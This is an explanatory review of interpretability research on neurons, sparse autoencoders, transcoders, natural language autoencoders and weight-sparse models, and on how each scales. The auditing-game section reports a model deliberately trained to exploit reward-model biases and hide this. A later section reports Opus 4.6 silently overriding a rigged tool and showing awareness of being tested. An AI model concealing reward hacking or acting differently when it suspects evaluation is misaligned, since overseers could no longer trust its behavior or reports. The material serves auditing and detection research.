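Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. By late 2026, several groups had found the neurons of modern language models much easier to describe than studies from 2023 suggested. Most of that change seems to come from better tools and different criteria, and no study has shown that neurons become clearer because a model is larger. In the study closest to a controlled comparison, larger models relied on more neurons for each token, but on a smaller share of their total.

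### What researchers found in 2023

The most discouraging result came from OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI also found that the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers were harder to explain. The low scores could mean that the neurons are unclear or that GPT-4 explained them poorly.

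In another experiment that year, researchers trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that may use only a few neurons, to detect properties of text in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented a property with fewer neurons, but the pattern varied. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others split into more specific properties as models grew, and many showed no clear trend. Even when a probe works well, its neurons may not be clear, because a neuron that fires on all Python code may fire on other things too.

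In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understand individual units in image models. They showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger model nor a larger training set made the task easier. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the classifier whose clarity had helped inspire Olah's conjecture. This is evidence against units generally becoming clearer as models grow, although the nine models also differed in architecture.

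### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behavior. In their main test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the model should prefer "like" to "likes" as the next word.

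They estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the units with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activation. If m is the difference in scores, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

Here "nothing" means every unit is set to its average. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's units set to their averages and the others left intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

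About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, which made neurons about as sparse as the latents of published autoencoders for the same model. Many earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' activations into the coordinates of the residual stream. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP, a better method of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

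Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. But a small circuit may still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions about state capitals, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence about the 23 chosen neurons, but the other 234 were not explained as well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

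Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion, but they weren't designed to show whether the gap between neurons and latents narrows as models grow. Arora and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through. This gating may let the models hold more features while keeping activity sparse. Mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly.

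### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns new features during training that branch off from the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

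If superposition is the explanation, a neuron's meanings should be unrelated things that rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization each new meaning should resemble one the neuron already had. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, and the meanings they gained seemed to him reasonable and adjacent to the earlier ones. This suggests recursive generalization, but it relies on his judgment of what counts as adjacent. A stricter test would have raters judge which of a neuron's meanings are related, without knowing the order in which they appeared, and compare those ratings with ratings of meanings drawn from different neurons.

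He also now thinks that the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1, detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

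The V-shape interpretation therefore covers images well beyond cats and cars, but it may be incomplete. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. One could measure how much the shape and the object each matter by showing the model plain V shapes, and cats in poses without a V.

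Another classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. If he is right, this influential example is not evidence for superposition. The toy networks still show that superposition can occur, but it is unclear how much of it real networks have.

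### What counts as one job?

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP like Qwen's, each neuron takes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and computes

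activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 when u is 2, and −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so its positive pole adds a multiple of w and its negative pole subtracts one. The two poles can respond to different text.

The share of clean poles may therefore be higher than the share of clean neurons. A neuron with unrelated functions at its positive and negative poles counts as two clean poles but not as a clean neuron. Even if the two functions were always related, and each pole independently had a 90% chance of being clean, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

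The result also depends on how many weak activations the auditor considers. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He says the share of neurons with a single meaning changes with the activation threshold, and that a single score should serve only as a rough guide.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 0.1% of tokens that match its main pattern, 1 on another 20% of tokens for various reasons, and 0 otherwise. Its strong activations have one clear meaning, so it could pass the 2026 audit. But a perfect description of the main pattern would explain only about 37% of the variance on ordinary text, less than the 50% that OpenAI's 2023 threshold required.

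### Size, tools or architecture?

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also reexamined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This is the most useful figure for judging the effect of size, because the earlier 1.7% came from the same model.

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
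| Units | About 307,000 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | Explanation captures over half of the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Better tools and a different criterion must account for nearly all of the increase from 1.7% to 70%, because the model didn't change and sampling error with 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points in each direction. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

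That leaves a difference of about 20 percentage points between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Some of the difference may come from size, but Qwen3-32B also had far more training data and uses gated MLPs, which GPT-2 XL lacks. The units also differ, because GPT-2's activation function makes large negative activations impossible, so each of its neurons has in effect one pole.

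Cammarata's own experiments with images suggest that architecture matters more than size. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He puts the share at 99–100% for a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars.

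This supports half of a claim that thezvi quotes from the essay, that bigger models learn "narrower neurons that are easier to recognize". The neurons did become narrower, but if the networks were readable at every size, making them larger made little difference to whether people could understand them. Narrow units can also get higher explanation scores simply because they are easier to describe, as with the latents of wide autoencoders.

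### The companion paper

Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, an open model with trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper, which appeared on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) bases its main findings on a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token.

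They first tested how many neurons matter at once. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect on the model's abilities modest, but a small increase in loss can be equivalent to training with much less compute. With the invented figures used earlier for GPT-4 (a loss of 2, of which 1.2 is reducible), a 2.9% increase would be like training with about 39% of the compute.

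Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by function, tracing which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons they affect. They call each group a mode. A majority of neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Grouping by function is a better standard than checking whether the activating passages look alike, because a neuron can serve the same function in passages on different topics. Their claim is more modest than the essay's title, since they accept that some neurons are polysemantic and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that people can describe.

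Finally, research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested them in three ways:

- A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations predicted from a description, in the range where the neuron is strongly active, undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.
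- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The third result is impressive because a vague description would be little help in setting a record. The first is less impressive because random text usually concerns another topic, so a description of the Titanic neuron as "ships" would probably pass. Passages about other ships would be a harder test.

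Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons are also most precise in these ranges. The researchers show that activations in the middle 94% have less effect, but they don't show what those activations mean.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

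Cammarata anticipated part of this objection. He doesn't think it matters much what counts as "one thing", and considers it far more important why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable reply if the question is how networks learn, but it helps less if someone wants to use the neuron as an alarm, since they couldn't tell from a label such as "iy" that the neuron also fires on "do it yourself".

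Nanda also worries that explanations of single neurons could be incomplete. In Hindustan Times' paraphrase, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which can form more than 100 billion pairs, so nobody could check even the pairs one by one. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, because each explanation limits what the neighboring neurons could be doing, much as filled-in answers do in a crossword. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

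Other researchers were also unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of a leading model's internals below 0.01%. Single neurons could still be readable, because knowing what each one represents doesn't explain how they work together. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on autoencoder scaling laws, seems to have been mildly positive. A post that thezvi quotes lists him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine".

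Independent support came in November from Anthropic's fellowship program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

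This makes some apparently muddled neurons look coherent, but someone who sees the "John" neuron fire still doesn't know whether the model is dealing with hacking or scripture. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

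Clear neurons wouldn't rule out superposition. Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons all add their vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so most of those vectors must overlap with others. Even if every neuron represented a single concept, working out which concepts are present in the residual stream would still require separating overlapping directions, as sparse autoencoders try to do.

Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition either, as Bricken and colleagues' counterexample showed. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three further possible causes, one of which is that features may be perpendicular to each other without lining up with neurons. For example, two neurons could store one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, although the network has only as many features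 as dimensions. Model size could therefore affect how readable neurons are differently from how much superposition a network has.

### The same test on 23 models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied one test to models of many sizes. It took the 2.9% increase in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a limit, and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to stay within it. The test covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them ordinary (dense) models and six of them mixtures of experts.

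In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
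| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every family. Some of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. The number needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 18 layers, to roughly 4,600 in the largest, which has 62.

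These counts are much larger than the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because keeping the overall loss low requires preserving everything that helps the model predict the next token. A circuit that chooses between "like" and "likes" needs only the neurons that affect that choice.

Limiting the increase in loss to 2.9% may also be more lenient on larger models, since the same increase sets them back more. A limit based on compute would be stricter for them and would probably make the number of neurons they need rise even faster.

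The post raises two doubts about the figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the share of neurons kept under their rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. The second doubt is that an expert's neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

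These results come from an informal post and measure sparsity, so they can't show whether larger models have clearer neurons. Neurons could be clear or muddled whether a model uses few or many. The results do show that a person explaining a whole prediction would have more neurons to read in a larger model, as with autoencoder latents on the GPT-4 family. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

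### A controlled test

Pythia would be a good model family for testing clarity directly. Its models share the same training data and span a wide range of sizes. Like GPT-2, they lack gated MLPs, so researchers wouldn't have to decide whether to count neurons or poles. Its training checkpoints would also let researchers see whether new meanings develop from old ones.

The design suggested earlier for autoencoder latents would also work for neurons. It uses one explainer model, random units matched by how often they activate, and randomized models as a control. The neurons should come from the same relative depths in each model. Their descriptions should be tested on passages that nearly match as well as random ones, and on activations from the whole range as well as the strongest. About 1,250 neurons per model would be enough to distinguish 70% from 75% fairly reliably.

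A second series with gated MLPs, trained on the same data, would separate the effect of architecture from that of size. If Cammarata's InceptionV1 results carry over to language models, neurons in the larger models should have narrower descriptions, but about the same share should pass at every size. If neurons do become clearer as models grow, the share that passes should rise even among neurons that activate equally often. The results would support superposition if the neurons that fail in small models combine meanings that blind raters consider unrelated, and larger models have separate neurons for those meanings.

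## Do other feature-finding methods scale better?

Nobody appears to have tested any of the main alternatives to sparse autoencoders on matched models of increasing size, so the evidence on scale is indirect. Cross-layer transcoders reconstructed a production model less accurately than a small one, even with more latents. Natural language autoencoders need no dictionary, but they get many details wrong. Weight-sparse transformers become easier to read as they get wider, but they take at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

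### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it can replace the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

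a₍ℓ₎ = JumpReLU(E₍ℓ₎ x₍ℓ₎)

ŷ₍ℓ₎ = D₍1→ℓ₎ a₍1₎ + D₍2→ℓ₎ a₍2₎ + … + D₍ℓ→ℓ₎ a₍ℓ₎

Here x₍ℓ₎ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a₍ℓ₎ is the list of latents that read from it, and ŷ₍ℓ₎ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Transcoders whose latents write to many layers give shorter results. When the small model completed an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents at layer 1. But if the model really does pass this information from layer to layer, the cross-layer transcoder hides that.

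Replacing every MLP in a model with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement improved as the dictionary grew. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model that Anthropic also studied, but we can compare reconstruction in the two models.

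| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized error | 0.115 | 0.217 |

Haiku's dictionary had three times as many latents as the small model's, and almost three times as many were active on each token, yet its error was nearly twice as high. The result for sparse autoencoders on the GPT-4 family points in the same direction, but the transcoder comparison is weaker evidence because the small model was not fine-tuned and the two transcoders were trained on different data. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of Haiku's latents represented richer abstractions than the small model's.

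### What tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To trace how the model produces a particular answer, researchers add the transcoder's errors back so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors. For example, an earlier latent with a value of 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 contributes 3. These contributions form an attribution graph, which researchers prune to its most influential parts and check by changing latents in the original model.

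Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

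Addition gave a more specific prediction. For 36 + 59, one set of latents estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed the last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and kept the original tens digit. But suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this pattern.

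Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the cases they published come from the successes. Even in those cases, they say the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to latents on the option labelled B. It doesn't show how the model recognized that 1945 was correct, because that step determines where the model attends. Reconstruction errors can also hide the whole computation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost everything in the graph at those words was unexplained error.

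Ameisen and colleagues found that reconstruction and automated interpretability scores improved with dictionary size, though the larger dictionaries also trained for longer. But on twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found that no latent was active on all twelve, and that latents became less general as dictionaries grew. Sparse autoencoders show the same feature splitting. The researchers dealt with it by grouping similar latents by hand.

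They also tested whether the replacement for the 18-layer model responds to changes as the original does. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. The differences grew in later layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. If the same happens in deeper models, long computations will be harder to trace, even with a dictionary that reconstructs each layer well.

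Training each latent also takes more compute when the subject model is larger. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train on 1 billion tokens. One with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations on 3 billion tokens, about 18 times as many. The additional latents and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the 9B model's longer activation vectors and additional layers.

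A sparse autoencoder stores two directions per latent, one for reading and one for writing. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate write direction for every layer it writes to, so in a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, it would have about 49 write directions on average. But cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents in total than separate transcoders for each layer, and Ameisen and colleagues found them at least as good as the separate ones for the same training compute.

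### Describing activations in words

The methods so far express an activation as a sum of directions that someone then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. Their method starts from two copies of the subject model:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's usual embedding and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
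- The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and turns it back into an activation.

If h is the original activation, z is the description and R is the reconstructor, the loss is

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize passages, and trained both copies on those summaries paired with the activations at the end of each passage. This training was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance.

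They then trained the two copies together. The reconstructor learned in the usual way, by comparing its output with the original activation. The verbalizer needed reinforcement learning, because you can't calculate a gradient through a choice of words. In the version for open models, it wrote several descriptions of the same activation, and training made the ones that led to more accurate reconstructions more likely. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting away from readable language.

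After this training, the descriptions explained 60–80% of the variance, which is a normalized error of 0.2 to 0.4. The scaling law for GPT-4 predicts an error of about 0.30 for a sparse autoencoder with 16.8 million latents and 32 active at once. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since the models differ and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one. Still, it is surprising that readable text can reconstruct activations about this well.

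Part of the reason may be that a text description can hold more information. At only 3 bits per token, a 500-token text could convey 1,500 bits, while choosing 32 latents out of 16.8 million conveys at most 650. The text would also take much longer to read than a few labels.

The study covered Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The method explained less of the variance in Opus 4.6's activations throughout training, but its descriptions of them did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information known to be in the activation. Perhaps larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct, but larger models are also better at describing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against using the results to compare model sizes, because the three had different training budgets and the differences between the models make the tests hard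 to compare.

### The auditing game

The clearest advantage over sparse autoencoders came from a test with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic trained the model on made-up documents about a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

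Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of a model's odd behavior. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

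For this test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the made-up documents. The sparse autoencoder had latents for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of biased reward models. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, so the method could represent the idea if trained on enough examples. The verbalizer didn't need those examples because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and kept what that model had learned.

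This inherited knowledge could be a major advantage for large models, which have learned many things too rare for a sparse autoencoder to pick up. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a verbalizer that has inherited information about the made-up study might mention it even when the activation contains little evidence of it. One could check this by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting how often it still mentions biased reward models.

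The success rate also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder used a layer just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often described individual biases, but not their common cause. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the made-up study almost immediately, and the tool gave no benefit.

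### Use on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, such as Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a native speaker of that language. The descriptions led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. These data are good evidence for the explanation because researchers could inspect them directly instead of relying on the descriptions.

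In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from sparse-autoencoder latents supported this, so circuit tracing can also work on Opus 4.6, at least for some prompts.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The rate rose when researchers steered the model toward the idea of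 a test and fell when they steered it away. The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 points, so they are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of what the model believes.

### Can fluent descriptions be wrong?

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a real collection of records that the passage didn't mention. General themes were correct more often than specific details, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

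Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reconstructor could in principle help identify the false claims. But the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

The two copies might also develop a private code, passing information through word choice or order rather than meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French only slightly reduced the variance it explained. They also edited a description of Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching edits throughout, then steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This succeeded about half the time, so the words have some causal connection to the model's behavior, though an imperfect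 one.

Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about its input. The verbalizer could correctly report that an activation concerns blackmail but add a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder can't make this error, although a person can misinterpret its latents. Results from the three Claude models don't show whether verbalizers for larger models would produce fewer errors or more convincing ones.

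Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. On Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning raised the explained variance from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. That is about 580 processor-hours for one layer, a modest amount. But describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. They suggest that sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers might use little enough compute to monitor every token during training.

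### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic described a more selective method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues). It looks only for concepts the model is ready to put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic.

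*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures how activations affect what the model later outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "France" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, while a push in another direction changes it by 4, −4 and 0. The averages are 3 and 0, so only the first direction has a consistent connection to the word. The J-space is the collection of patterns the lens finds.

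*A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that each pattern corresponds to a particular word, though the model may represent the concept without saying the word. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

Anthropic reports that a pattern for "France" can serve several purposes, such as recalling the country's capital, currency or continent. These patterns affect performance on multi-step tasks, though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. When researchers blocked them, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its higher-order abilities.

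Reconstruction error would be the wrong test for this method, which is designed to leave out most of the activation. The blocking experiment is a better test, and it suggests that the small part the lens selects is important for reasoning. But the J-space can't provide a full inventory of what a model represents, because it excludes most of what produces fluent speech, grammar and simple recall.

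Anthropic demonstrated the method on Claude, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither shows how the J-space changes with model size. Since each pattern corresponds to a word, the number of patterns should depend more on vocabulary size than on model size. That would keep the list manageable for a large model, but a concept that no single word expresses could appear only as a combination of several patterns.

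### Training a model to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed how the model is trained instead of building a tool to interpret a finished one. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

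The researchers trained these OpenAI models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

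The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the string. The circuit has no reconstruction error, like circuits made of ordinary neurons.

Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake the sparse model would make. The model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, so the circuit found in the sparse model also helped predict their behavior.

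Increasing a model's sparsity at a fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model can spread the same connections over more neurons. With 10 million connections, for example, going from 10,000 to 20,000 neurons would cut the average per neuron from 1,000 to 500.

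This is the most encouraging trend with model size among the four methods, but it comes from small models and easy tasks. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Their models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, but at the current ratio the largest would take at least 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3. They don't expect the method ever to produce a competitive frontier model.

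Even on simple tasks, some neurons were involved in several unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues also expect explanations of complex behavior to become extremely large, and they acknowledge that some of this behavior may have no simple description.

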